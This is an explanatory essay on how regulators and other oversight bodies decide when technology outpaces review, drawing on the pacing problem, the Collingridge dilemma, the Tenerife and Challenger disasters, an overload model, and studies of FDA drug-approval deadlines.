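# How well oversight institutions decide when technology changes faster than they can review it

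## What it means for review to fall behind technology

Oversight institutions decide whether a new product or practice may go ahead, and on what terms. Medicines regulators, patent offices, bank supervisors and aviation authorities do this for governments, and safety teams at some AI companies do something similar when they assess a model before its release. All of them have limited staff and time, and they often know less about a product than the firm that built it. How well they decide depends partly on how quickly the product or practice changes.

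### Regulatory lag, the pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Regulatory lag is the time between a change in technology and the oversight body's decision or rule about it. (In utility price-setting, the term instead means the time between rate reviews, according to the Regulation Body of Knowledge's *Regulatory Lag*.) Some lag is unavoidable because nobody can examine a product before it exists. Margan's *The Pacing Problem Unplugged* treats it as normal for rules to arrive after an innovation, and reserves the term "pacing problem" for lag that is "inordinate and unreasonable".

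More commonly, the pacing problem is the general claim that technology persistently changes faster than the laws and institutions that govern it. Kaal, in *Dynamic Regulation Via Investment Data as a Remedy for Law's Diminishing Capacity*, splits the claim into two trends. Innovation speeds up while government rulemaking slows down, largely because agencies carry heavier legal and evidentiary burdens than they once did. Lawyers call the slowdown ossification. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, explains that a US agency that wants to issue a rule must produce cost-benefit analyses and environmental assessments, satisfy executive overseers, and have its lawyers redraft the text to guard against possible lawsuits. A rule aimed at one form of online deception may be useless by the time it takes effect.

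Many old rules also stay in force without being updated. Thierer, in *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*, cites a 2017 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, which found that 68 per cent of US federal regulations had never been updated and another 17 per cent only once. He attributes this partly to more pressing problems replacing earlier ones by the time lawmakers begin to understand them. The Deloitte figures are weaker evidence of outdated rules than they seem, though, because a rule that nobody has revised may still work.

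Much of this writing skips the question of how much lag would count as a problem. Bennett Moses, in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, points out that people who complain that the law fails to "keep up" rarely define what that would mean, and that most inventions require no change in the law. For example, killing someone with a newly designed device is still murder. *Does technology really outpace policy, and does it matter?* (Aspray and Doty, 2023) sets out twelve arguments that technology does outpace policy, drawn mostly from weaknesses in American policy making, and seven criticisms of that claim. The claim is plausible in particular fields, such as AI, where rules do trail the systems they cover, but it is much harder to establish for technology as a whole.

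Speed is only part of the difficulty. In 1980 David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology policy, described the "dilemma of control", now usually called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people could still change it easily, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Later the harms are plain, but firms have invested, and other technologies and habits have come to depend on it. By then, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). A regulator that responds faster still faces this dilemma, because it has to decide when less is known about the harms.

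Collingridge's own remedies concerned the technology more than the regulator's speed. According to Genus and Stirling, he advised keeping several technical options open, choosing systems that still perform tolerably despite mistakes, and managing entrenchment before it sets in. A system of many small units is easier to change than one with a few very large units and specialised, capital-intensive infrastructure. His aim was "corrigibility", the ability to correct a decision after it turns out to be wrong.

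### Three ways to fall behind

An institution may fall behind because it receives more applications than its staff have time to review, even if they understand each one and the rules fit. The limit in this case is review capacity, the amount of competent review the institution can complete in a given time.

Items may also be too new for reviewers to understand. Reviewers then do not know which tests to ask for or what an early failure would look like, and hiring more people with the same training will not solve this problem. They may miss a hazard that a specialist would have seen, or demand far more evidence than the product warrants because it is unfamiliar.

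The remaining problem is that the rules' own categories may no longer fit. Friedman (2001), in *Does Technology Require New Law?*, counts this among the main effects of technology on law. When the facts a law implicitly relies on change, its concepts can become "obsolete, even meaningless". Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, uses the textbook rule "no vehicles in the park" as an example. The rule would ban, for no good reason, a bubble car that makes no noise or pollution and bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits. It would not cover a noisy hover car flying above the park, even though that car does what the rule was meant to prevent.

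New technology can make it unclear how an existing law applies. Before in vitro fertilisation, the woman who bore a child was also its genetic mother, so a law giving custody to "the mother" needed no definition. Afterwards, the word could refer to two people. When a divorcing couple in Tennessee fought over their frozen embryos, the trial court treated the embryos as children and gave custody to the wife. An appeal court ordered joint control, and the state's Supreme Court then held that embryos were neither persons nor property and weighed the couple's interests instead. It was similarly unclear whether software was a good or a service, which determined what commercial law applied to it.

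Bennett Moses distinguishes vagueness that a lawmaker can foresee, such as whether a bicycle is a vehicle, from vagueness about things nobody has imagined. Careful drafting can resolve only the first kind, so Bennett Moses looks to agencies, courts and law reform bodies to keep adjusting the rules after they are enacted.

That adjustment can take decades. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 targeted hackers who broke into sensitive systems, and it punished anyone who "exceeds authorized access". Congress widened it in 1996 to cover practically any machine connected to the internet. As computers then spread through offices, an employee who checked personal email against company policy could arguably be breaking the law. According to Dickinson, lower courts disagreed about the clause for years, until the Supreme Court narrowed it in 2021 in the case of a police officer who had looked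 up a licence plate for private reasons in a database he was allowed to use. Congress was partly responsible because it chose the broad wording in 1996, but the spread of computers made it possible to apply the clause to ordinary office work.

The right remedy depends on why review has fallen behind. More reviewers will shorten a queue, and specialist knowledge will help with an unfamiliar product, but neither will help an official who must apply a definition that no longer fits the technology.

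### What counts as a good decision

Decision quality has two parts. Procedural quality is the care reviewers took in gathering the relevant evidence, testing the applicant's claims and considering what would change their minds. Outcome quality concerns the errors and harms that follow the decision. Careful review can still lead to harm if a product has a defect that no available test could have found, and a product approved carelessly may happen to be safe.

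People ultimately care about outcomes, but in a fast-moving field a product may be off the market before anyone has counted its effects. Observers then judge institutions by their procedures, which can be misleading. In Dickinson's account, for example, rulemaking lawyers take great care, but much of it goes into making sure rules survive a lawsuit.

An institution can decide poorly in three ways. It can approve something it should have stopped or changed (a false approval), stop or hold up something it should have let through (a false refusal), or take too long to decide. Delay overlaps with false refusal, because a good product is in effect refused while it waits. It still needs counting separately, since it affects every item in the queue whatever the eventual decision. When a product is already on sale and the institution is slow to restrict it, delay has the same effect as a false approval.

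False approvals are usually the easiest of these to see, because they leave injured people, a product to blame and an official who signed. Dickinson uses the example of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. If the agency approves a drug that proves harmful, the public blames the agency. If it delays or refuses a drug that would have worked, patients suffer or die of the disease they already had, and nobody can say which of them the drug would have saved. A refusal also tends to prevent officials from getting the evidence that could prove it wrong, since a drug that never reaches patients produces no record of how it would have affected them. Officials therefore have a personal reason to prefer caution.

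Dickinson argues from incentives and does not count how many good drugs the agency has held back. Dickinson also opposes most technology-specific regulation. But the argument does point to a bias in the record. A tally of scandals will make a slow institution look better than a fast one, even if the slow one does more harm.

### A backlog, worked through

A hypothetical office has 6,000 staff hours a month and spends 60 on each review, so it can complete 100 reviews a month. If 90 applications arrive each month, the office keeps up and has 600 hours left for hard cases.

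Arrivals then rise to 120 files a month while reviewers still finish 100, so the backlog grows by 20 files a month and reaches 240 after a year. Someone who applies then waits 240 ÷ 100 = 2.4 months before a reviewer opens the file. After another year at the same rate, the wait doubles to 4.8 months.

To prevent a backlog, the office would have to complete 120 reviews in the same 6,000 hours. That allows 50 hours each, a cut of about 17 per cent. Delaying the cut would make it larger. If the office lets the queue grow for a year and then clears it over the next twelve months, it must finish 140 reviews a month (120 new files and 20 old ones), which leaves about 43 hours for each.

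Unfamiliar products can produce the same result even if applications don't rise. If 90 applications still arrive each month but each now takes 80 hours to review because the product is unfamiliar, the office can complete only 75 a month. After a year, 180 applications are waiting.

These calculations assume that reviewers work at a steady rate however long the queue. That is optimistic, because overload can cause further overload once it passes a tipping point. The totals also do not show whether the ten hours cut from each review had been spent on duplicated paperwork or on checking the applicant's summary against the raw data. Outsiders cannot tell which work was cut if the office publishes only the size of its backlog.

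It could respond to the 20 extra files in several ways:

- **Queue.** Each review keeps its 60 hours, and applicants bear the cost as delay.
- **Hire.** The office needs 1,200 more hours a month, a fifth more staff. Experienced reviewers have to train the newcomers, so capacity may dip before it rises.
- **Thin out each review.** Every file gets 50 hours, including the dangerous ones.
- **Triage.** If 40 of the 120 files are routine and get 30 hours each, the other 80 can keep their full 60. This works only if staff can tell early on which files are routine, and that is hardest with new technology.
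- **Delegate.** In delegated review, the regulated firm or a third party does the work on the regulator's behalf. The reviewer may then have a stake in approval, and the office still needs enough expertise to check what comes back.
- **Move checks to after release.** The office approves sooner and watches what happens. It needs reliable reports of harm and the power to withdraw a product, and it runs into the later half of Collingridge's dilemma if people have come to depend on the product by then.

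Real institutions mix these. Some of the load is also foreseeable. Kaal suggests that regulators track start-up investment to see which technologies are coming. This would give them time to hire or train staff before the files arrive.

### Objections to the pacing problem

Some scholars reject the picture of a race between law and technology. Jones (2017), in *Does Technology Drive Law?*, calls the pacing problem a form of technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adjust. Jones argues that if an invention's features drove the law, the same invention should strain the law in the same way wherever it appeared, and lead to similar changes. Jones finds instead that the legal strains and changes associated with the printing press, cameras, computers, drones and the internet varied a great deal between places and periods. Sheila Jasanoff,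 who founded Harvard's programme in science and technology studies, takes a related position in the University of Oxford's *Clarendon Law Lectures 2025-26*. The abstract says that the image of law trailing behind science "profoundly misrepresents" how the two shape each other.

There is good evidence that governments help set the pace of technological change. Bennett Moses notes that they have subsidised railways and high-performance computing, and have required health insurers to cover in vitro fertilisation. Governments can also choose to let review lag. A legislature that funds a technology but declines to fund its reviewers is, in effect, choosing a backlog. Thierer, who accepts that the pacing problem is real, still puts much of the blame on members of Congress who would rather pass hard questions to agencies and criticise the results.

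The objection rules out the idea that law must always fall behind technology. It has less force against the narrower worry about capacity, because 20 unread files pile up each month whether the extra applications come from the inner logic of invention or from a subsidy. Jones shows that societies responded differently to the same machines, but not whether any of them responded in time.

Another objection is that waiting is often wise. Dickinson would let innovation proceed until it demonstrably causes harm, and would leave most of the response to courts, which apply general rules such as negligence and fraud to known facts. Past alarms over novels, radio and comic books look foolish now. But these examples come mainly from media, where society could usually change its mind later without losing much, so they are a poor guide to aircraft or medicines, whose first failure may kill people. Thierer,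 who also advocates light regulation, accepts precaution where the likely harms are irreversible or catastrophic.

A regulator also has to learn something while it waits. Waiting leads to a better decision if the regulator collects reports of harm in the meantime and keeps the power to act on them. If it collects nothing, it will know little more after five years than it did at the start, and the technology will be harder to change.

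## How organisations misread danger under pressure

The backlog example assumed that reviewers work equally well however many files are waiting. Research on accidents gives some reason to doubt this. People who are short of time tend to notice less, and engineers who have known about a fault for years may stop treating it as one. Most of this research concerns cockpits, warships and rocket launches, though, and some of it applies to a regulator's office much better than the rest.

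### Sensemaking and the Tenerife collision

Sensemaking is how people in an organisation decide what is going on when events do not fit their expectations. The organisational psychologist Karl Weick, who developed the idea, observed that people in a confusing situation want an explanation quickly, so they settle for a plausible one before they know whether it is accurate. This can be dangerous with unfamiliar equipment. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* gives the example of Air Canada, where mistaken folklore spread about how to operate the spoilers (panels that reduce a wing's lift) on the then-new DC-8 jets.

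Weick analysed the collision of two Boeing 747s at Tenerife in the Canary Islands on 27 March 1977, which killed 583 people. Both aircraft had diverted to Tenerife because a bomb had closed the airport at Las Palmas, where they were due to land. McCreary, Pollard and colleagues (1998), in *Human Factors*, describe what followed. The Pan Am crew were ready to leave when Las Palmas reopened, but the KLM aircraft was blocking them, and its crew took more than two hours to refuel and reboard the passengers. By then the KLM crew were close to the legal limit on their working hours. Cloud and fog had cut visibility to as little as 300 metres, so everyone depended on the radio to know where the aircraft were. The controllers, working in a second language, sent the KLM aircraft to the far end of the runway and told the Pan Am crew to taxi along the same runway behind it.

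The crews knew how to deal with each of these problems. *Disaster Dynamics* (Rudolph and Repenning, 2002) summarises Weick's explanation, which relies on the psychologist George Mandler's theory that every interruption to a plan raises physiological arousal and uses up attention. As interruptions accumulate, people take in fewer cues. The KLM crew could not follow their planned route home, manoeuvre their large aircraft normally on the narrow runways, or communicate with the tower as clearly as usual. The captain was also worried that the weather would worsen again, and the cockpit recorder picked up him urging the others to hurry, according to SmartCockpit's *Hurry Up Syndrom*.

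The tower then read out the route the KLM aircraft should fly after departure, which was not permission to take off. While the first officer was still reading it back, the captain released the brakes. The first officer radioed either that they were "at takeoff" or that they were taking off (the recording is unclear). The controller thought he meant that the aircraft was waiting in position, said "okay", and after a pause told the crew to stand by. As he did, the Pan Am crew radioed that they were still on the runway. The two transmissions overlapped, and the KLM crew heard mostly a squeal. The controller asked the Pan Am crew to report when they were clear, and apparently only the KLM flight engineer noticed this. He asked whether the other aircraft was off the runway, and the captain answered emphatically that it was. The two aircraft collided about 13 seconds later.

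Weick also suggested that people under stress fall back on what they learned first. The KLM captain had been an instructor for more than ten years, and in simulator sessions the instructor plays the controller and gives permission to take off. Weick's explanation fits the facts, but he inferred it after the crash, and nobody had measured the crew's stress. Rank may explain the crew's silence just as well. The captain had recently examined the first officer, who softened his remarks when speaking to the captain. McCreary and colleagues cite a US safety board analysis of 37 major accidents, 17 of which involved a first officer who failed to monitor or challenge the captain properly.

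### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

The KLM crew misread their situation within minutes, while staff at the US space agency, NASA, misread a fault over nearly a decade. The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew, because the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets let hot gas through. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called the process behind the decision to launch the "normalisation of deviance". It is the gradual acceptance of warning signs as normal because earlier ones did no harm. As Vaughan explains in *Theorizing disaster* (2004), the same five steps recurred launch after launch:

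1. Engineers found a sign of possible danger, such as a burnt O-ring.
2. They officially acknowledged it as a danger.
3. They reviewed the evidence.
4. They officially accepted the risk.
5. The shuttle flew and returned safely, and the damage they had accepted became the standard for judging the next case.

The 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident documents how far that standard moved. The designers had expected that hot gas would never touch the rings. In 1977 a pressure test showed that the joint opened under load, although the contractor, Morton Thiokol, had calculated that it would close. In November 1981 the second shuttle flight came back with a ring eroded 0.053 inches deep. That was the worst erosion ever found on the main ring in that type of joint, so later damage could look mild by comparison.

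More erosion followed in February 1984. Thiokol had calculated that gas could erode at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and a laboratory test showed that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal. Based on that margin of 0.005 inches, NASA decided that erosion was no reason to delay launches.

One of the safety checks may have made the problem worse. Technicians tested each joint between booster segments for leaks by forcing air into it, and in early 1984 they began using a higher pressure. Engineers soon suspected that the air was blowing holes in the putty that shielded the rings. Only one of the first nine flights had shown joint damage, but more than half of the flights after the change did.

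Vaughan began her research believing, as the Commission did, that managers had knowingly broken rules to keep to the schedule, but she changed her mind after reading the original records. The phrase "acceptable risk", which had shocked one commissioner, appeared on the charts for every part of the shuttle because NASA's procedures required it. In July 1985, after a backup ring had eroded as well, NASA placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters, and a manager waived it before each of the remaining flights. Under NASA's rules, a constraint required an extra review, and a waiver was the signed record that the review had taken place, but outsiders thought the manager was ignoring a ban. Engineers who later opposed the Challenger launch had earlier judged the joints safe to fly in written assessments.

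Vaughan therefore had to explain how careful people following the rules got it so wrong. Part of her answer is that the evidence reached them in a misleading order. After a flight with damage, engineers would make a repair and several clean flights would follow, which suggested that the repair had worked. Some damage came from conditions that seemed unlikely to recur, and once damage was frequent it seemed routine. Staff were also short of time. A booster manager told Vaughan that the rising launch rate was "burying" them in paperwork. Another spent more time on parachute faults than on O-rings, because losing a booster at sea cost money. Senior officials saw little of the detail, since arguments that had taken a day at the lowest level of review were cut to two pages and ten minutes by the time they reached the top.

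The night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F. Their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them, and the temperature at lift-off was 36°F, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. The engineers did not have enough data to persuade NASA. But the flight records that the Presidential Commission later tabulated show that all four earlier launches with joints colder than 65°F damaged at least one O-ring, while about half of the warmer flights damaged none. NASA and Thiokol had this information, but nobody had analysed it properly in time for the meeting. The Commission also found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative.

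Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who fought hardest against the launch, objected to Vaughan's account: "You make us sound like puppets." But later events support her view that the trouble went beyond a few managers. NASA moved or retired the managers responsible after 1986, yet in 2003 it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, to a strike by insulating foam, which had been hitting shuttles for years. In *System Effects*, Vaughan finds the same pattern of accepted damage in both cases. The official investigators of the Columbia accident agreed, but Vaughan worked on their staff, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

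*Organizational disasters* (Choo, 2008) describes Barry Turner's analysis of 84 British accident inquiries, which found that warnings typically went unheeded over a long "incubation period". Studies like this start from disasters, and inquiry reports cannot show how often similar warnings were not followed by an accident. They therefore make danger look easier to spot than it was.

### A model of overload

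Weick and Vaughan focused mainly on events that people failed to understand. Rudolph and Repenning studied what happens when people understand each event but face too many at once. They built a mathematical model from Tenerife and similar cases. In one of these, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. The crew had seven minutes to identify the approaching aircraft during a gun battle, with a jammed gun and sometimes different messages in each ear.

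In the model, an interruption is an unexpected outside event that stops people from completing a task or plan. It counts only if they already know how to deal with it and must do so to survive or to keep their position. Harder interruptions count for more, because the unit is one mental step. Unresolved interruptions accumulate in a stock, and a mishandled one stays there until someone gets it right. Four relationships drive the model:

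- Change in the stock = arrival rate − resolution rate
- Required rate = stock ÷ time available to clear it
- Stress = required rate ÷ normal rate
- Resolution rate = normal rate × effect of stress on performance

The normal rate is 10 interruptions a minute. If 10 are waiting and the crew want to clear them within a minute, the required rate is 10 a minute and stress is 1. If 20 are waiting, stress is 2.

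The effect of stress follows the Yerkes-Dodson law, which dates from 1908. As stress increases, performance rises to a peak and then falls. Before the peak, a larger stock of unresolved interruptions makes people work faster, which brings the stock back down. Past the peak, a larger stock makes them resolve fewer interruptions, so the stock can grow further. Rudolph and Repenning compare this to plugging the drain of a bath while the tap is running.

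The stock of unresolved interruptions holds steady only when people resolve them as fast as new ones arrive. As the stock grows, the resolution rate rises and then falls, so it matches any arrival rate below its peak at two points. The equilibrium on the rising side is stable because small disturbances die away. The one on the falling side is unstable and is the tipping point. Between the peak and the tipping point, people work more slowly than at their best but still resolve interruptions faster than new ones arrive, so they recover. Beyond the tipping point, they fall further and further behind.

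### What the simulations showed

Rudolph and Repenning first raised the arrival rate of interruptions by 100 per cent for one minute. The stock of unresolved interruptions jumped, people worked faster, and the system returned to normal. They then repeated the test with a rise of 120 per cent, which at a base rate of 10 a minute meant only two more interruptions. The resolution rate rose briefly, then began to fall. At about the seventh minute it dropped below the arrival rate, which had long since returned to normal, and the system collapsed.

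In the next two simulations, arrivals varied randomly around an average of 10 a minute. The standard deviation, which measures how widely arrivals spread around that average, was 1 in the first simulation, and the system coped even with a busy spell at around the sixtieth minute. When the standard deviation was 2, the same spell pushed the system past the tipping point. It collapsed within a few minutes, having run without trouble for more than fifty.

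In Rudolph and Repenning's simulations, low variation delayed collapse but did not rule it out. They ran 1,000 simulations at each of twelve levels of variation, and the average time to collapse fell exponentially as variation increased. At the lowest level, some simulations lasted 15,000 minutes, or more than ten days, but one collapsed after 78 minutes because of a streak of bad luck.

People with more spare capacity can absorb larger shocks. As the average rate of incoming work rises towards the most they can handle, the stable equilibrium and the tipping point move closer together. At full capacity the two meet, and the slightest disturbance starts a collapse. Extra staff or better filtering can move the tipping point further away, but it still exists as long as work accumulates and enough stress eventually lowers performance.

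People inside such a system get little warning. Until the tipping point, working a bit harder has always been enough, so they expect it to be enough next time.

### Why quantity and novelty need opposite remedies

In a crisis of novelty, nobody has a suitable response ready, and the usual advice is to step back, question assumptions and devise one. In a crisis of quantity, people know how to handle each problem, and stopping to rethink can make things worse because unresolved problems pile up in the meantime. Rudolph and Repenning argue that the best protection is often a rule made in advance and followed without question. Climbers on Everest, for example, commonly set a time at which everyone must turn back, wherever they are. They set it at base camp because thin air impairs judgement near the summit.

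The two remedies conflict when a crisis is both unfamiliar and urgent. At Mann Gulch in Montana, 13 men died fighting a wildfire that was much larger than they had expected and approaching fast. Dropping their heavy tools would have helped them escape, but they did not recognise this as an option. Their familiar routine was the wrong response, and they had almost no time to find another. Before the Challenger disaster, the same two problems developed more slowly. The O-ring damage was new, and it was also one of many open risk items that staff had to settle before a launch date.

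A team can prepare for such cases by routinely taking a short time to rethink. Rudolph observed trainee doctors in simulated emergencies, who often skipped the usual list of possible diagnoses when time was short. When instructors made them think aloud and list four or five symptoms and hypotheses, they often found a better answer in under two minutes. These observations were preliminary, and the approach is only practical if the patient can wait that long.

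### Does this apply to regulators?

Part of the model applies easily to regulators. Applications pile up much as interruptions do, and the formula for stress shows why deadlines matter. The office in the earlier example had 240 files waiting and could complete 100 a month. Stress would be 2.4 if it had to clear them in one month and 0.8 if it had three. A regulator that can extend its deadlines can therefore reduce its stress in a way that a crew on a runway cannot, although applicants then wait longer.

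The claim that overload leads to collapse is much less secure. It depends on the inverted-U curve, which Yerkes and Dodson derived from giving electric shocks to mice in a maze. Critics doubt that the result holds in other settings and say that "stress" has become too vague a term. Rudolph and Repenning reply that experiments on people processing information under time pressure tend to find the curve, but they concede that studies of strain over weeks or months often do not. McCreary and colleagues report research in which groups that worked well together performed better as stress increased. The simulations cannot settle this because they assume the curve.

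A months-long backlog might still reduce an office's output for other reasons, such as experienced reviewers resigning or applicants taking up staff time by asking about their files. Rudolph and Repenning suggest looking for a growing backlog alongside output that first rises and then falls. A regulator could check its monthly figures for this pattern.

Those figures could mislead it, however. In the model, people discover errors immediately and mishandled items stay in the stock. In a regulator's office, a careless review removes a file from the backlog just as a careful one does, and the mistake may not surface for years. An overloaded office could therefore keep its output steady while its decisions got worse, and the decline would not show in its backlog.

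Vaughan's account fits regulators better because it covers years of paperwork and formal meetings, includes overseers, and does not depend on adrenaline. NASA's external safety panel was independent, but it inspected infrequently and heard only about problems that NASA's engineers already considered serious. The internal safety staff got their money and authority from the organisation they were checking. After Challenger, the Commission called for a safety office with authority over all the others. NASA created the office without that authority, and later budget cuts reduced the safety staff again.

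In Vaughan's view, the Commission made similar mistakes. It had three months to investigate, so its members relied on summaries from staff investigators and searched the archive by keyword. Fifteen working engineers had taken part in the discussion on the night before the launch, but the Commission called only the seven who had opposed launching, which made the dispute look simpler than it had been.

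Warnings can also reach the right people and still have no effect. Choo describes how an internal audit at Barings Bank in 1994 found that one trader, Nick Leeson, ran both the trading and the record-keeping at its Singapore futures business. Several top executives saw the report, but they regarded Leeson as a star and did not separate the roles. His losses bankrupted the bank in early 1995.

### High-reliability organisations

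Some organisations work under constant pressure and have fewer accidents than their conditions suggest. Researchers call them high-reliability organisations, and the usual examples are aircraft carriers, air traffic control centres and nuclear power plants. Their record is the main evidence cited against the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and leave no slack between one failure and the next.

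Researchers observed that staff in these organisations paid close attention to small failures and distrusted simple explanations. In an emergency, decisions moved to whoever knew most about the problem, whatever their rank. Weick and Karlene Roberts, who studied flight decks, used the term "heedful interrelating" for the way crews kept one another informed and adjusted quickly to changes. Some researchers watched people at work, which avoids the hindsight of an accident inquiry. Vaughan did fieldwork in four air traffic control facilities for her book *Dead Reckoning*, as she explains in ASA Culture Section's *four questions for diane vaughan* (2018).

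Even so, these organisations can be overloaded. Weick and Roberts described a night on a carrier when five aircraft were on final approach, three of them with mechanical trouble, while others waited to take off. Controllers eventually diverted the worst affected to an airfield on land. The aircraft ran out of fuel on the way, and its crew ejected safely. Weick and Roberts treated the loss of the aircraft, worth at least $38 million, as a breakdown in coordination. Rudolph and Repenning think diverting it may have prevented something worse, because this reduced the load and the other aircraft landed without incident. Both readings are plausible, and a single incident is not enough evidence to choose between them.

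A more serious objection for regulators is that high-reliability organisations mostly run familiar technology. An experienced air traffic controller can deal with another aircraft on approach in a few mental steps, and knows what a normal approach looks like well enough to notice when something is wrong. The space shuttle, by contrast, remained experimental, although NASA treated it as an operational vehicle after four flights. Every mission produced anomalies in many of its parts, so engineers looking closely for small failures would have found hundreds without learning which one mattered. The Columbia investigators still recommended that NASA adopt some of the habits of high-reliability organisations, including less reliance on hierarchy and more deference to engineers.

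Controllers also find out within minutes whether they judged a situation correctly, whereas an official who approves a new product may wait years.

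## Drug approval deadlines at the US Food and Drug Administration

Drug approval is one of the few fields where researchers can check whether hurried review leads to worse decisions. The FDA publishes each drug's approval date, and later safety warnings and withdrawals are also public, so researchers can compare drugs the agency approved under time pressure with those it approved at other times. They have argued for years, though, about which drugs belong in each group.

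### The 1992 bargain

For two decades before 1992, the FDA had no time limit for reviewing a new drug. Critics complained more about how long it took to approve drugs than about the ones it refused. To speed up reviews, the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 required drug companies to pay fees, which the agency would use to hire more reviewers. In return, the agency would work to deadlines.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) describes how the deadlines work. The review period starts when a company submits its application. The agency originally had 12 months to review a standard drug. After Congress renewed the law in 1997, this fell to 10 months. The agency has six months for a "priority" drug, which treats a condition with no satisfactory therapy or significantly improves on existing treatments.

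The FDA promised to decide nine out of ten applications on time. No law requires this, but Congress must periodically renew the agency's power to collect the fees that help fund its reviews, and ties renewal to the agency's record on deadlines. By 2008 the fees covered about half of the $680 million the FDA spent reviewing new drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The drug centre's staff grew from 1,041 in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, and the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

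The bargain also changed what reviewers had to worry about. Everyone can see a missed deadline immediately, and it may cost the agency money, whereas a poor approval may not be discovered for years. Once a drug has missed its deadline, it can no longer count towards the year's target, so reviewers have less reason to hurry.

### Approvals bunched before the deadline

Carpenter and colleagues studied the timing of 1,034 drugs with new active ingredients that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of review, they estimated the "hazard" of approval, which is the chance that the agency approves a drug that month if it has not already done so. They adjusted for the size of the drug centre's staff and for differences between the 50 largest companies.

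For priority drugs with a six-month deadline, the FDA was about eight times as likely to approve a pending drug in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, that likelihood had fallen nearly twelvefold from its sixth-month level. Before the deadlines existed, the agency had been less likely to approve a drug in the sixth month than in the fourth or the eighth. Standard drugs showed a similar peak in the twelfth month, and when their deadline moved to ten months, the peak moved too, which is hard to explain by anything except the deadline.

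Bunching is harmless if reviewers just finish the same work a little sooner. To find out whether the decisions also got worse, Carpenter and colleagues studied what happened to 337 drugs that the agency approved between 1993 and 2007, comparing those approved in the last two months before the deadline with those approved at any other time. Their model accounted for the disease, the year of application, priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease and the company's experience.

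| What happened after approval | Odds ratio for drugs approved just before the deadline | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| New black-box warning (the most serious kind on a US label) | 3.27 | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.92 | 1.5 to 32 |
| Company stopped selling a dosage form | 1.54 | 0.8 to 2.9 |

The confidence intervals, calculated from the standard errors that Carpenter and colleagues report, are very wide. Few drugs are withdrawn for safety reasons, so the true odds ratio for withdrawals could be modest or very large. The result for dosage forms could easily be due to chance. Drugs approved just before the deadline also led to about 70 per cent more safety alerts.

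The paper also describes its odds ratios as if they were ratios of probabilities, but the two are not quite the same. If 5 per cent of other drugs later received a black-box warning, an odds ratio of 3.27 would mean that about 15 per cent of the deadline drugs did, which is slightly less than three times the rate.

Carpenter and colleagues suspect the trouble arises near the end of a review, when officials settle the wording of the label and may consult an advisory committee of outside experts. The label tells doctors what dose to give and which patients should avoid the drug, so a careless label can make even a good drug harmful. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff complained that they had too little time to debate applications, and the inspectors described a rush to finish labels.

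The use of advisory committees also provides some evidence. Among drugs approved between 1986 and 2006, those under a deadline were significantly less likely to go before a committee. Drugs approved in the final two months before their deadline also seemed less likely to do so, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of two models. Carpenter and colleagues did not test whether skipping a committee or rushing a label led to later safety problems, so their explanation is plausible but unproven.

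### The dispute over the 2008 study

Carpenter had already published a similar analysis with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008. It covered 313 drugs approved between 1993 and 2004. Of the 97 approved within two months of the deadline, 14 per cent later had a severe safety problem, meaning a withdrawal or a new black-box warning, compared with 3 per cent of the other 216.

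The FDA immediately rejected the findings. Janet Woodcock, who ran its drug evaluation, called the deadlines "guidelines" and said the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready. A colleague had authorised managers to miss a deadline if necessary. The agency also said it could not reproduce the numbers. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director, said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. Carpenter's team had put that share at less than a third.

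Carpenter corrected the figures that July. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that he admitted leaving out "four or five" black-box warnings, but said the FDA's own records had also missed many. He published his raw data and a 151-page memo. In the revised figures, 15 per cent of 88 deadline drugs had a severe safety problem, compared with 5 per cent of 226 others.

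The correction reduced the gap from more than fourfold to about threefold. But the revised percentages represent only about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so moving a few drugs between groups could change the result considerably. Clark Nardinelli, an FDA economist, challenged the study in a letter to the journal. He also co-wrote a 2017 analysis that *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) cites as evidence against the study's robustness.

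### Were the other drugs a fair comparison?

The FDA can meet a deadline by either approving an application or turning it down and explaining what is missing. A company that is turned down may do more work and apply again, which is one reason the average review could take 19 months when the deadline for standard drugs was 10.

Many of the drugs in the comparison group may therefore have had a second round of review, with new data or a better label. If so, they could have turned out safer even if nobody rushed the deadline drugs. An extra month before the first deadline might do little good if it was the additional evidence that protected patients.

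The bias could also run in the opposite direction. Drugs that fail their first review probably have more problems to begin with, which would make the comparison group look less safe. The published totals don't show which effect is larger.

Second rounds of review might also help explain why the two sides counted so differently. Suppose the FDA gave a resubmitted application its own deadline and approved the drug just before that deadline. The agency would count this as an approval at the deadline, but someone counting from the original application would put the drug in the comparison group.

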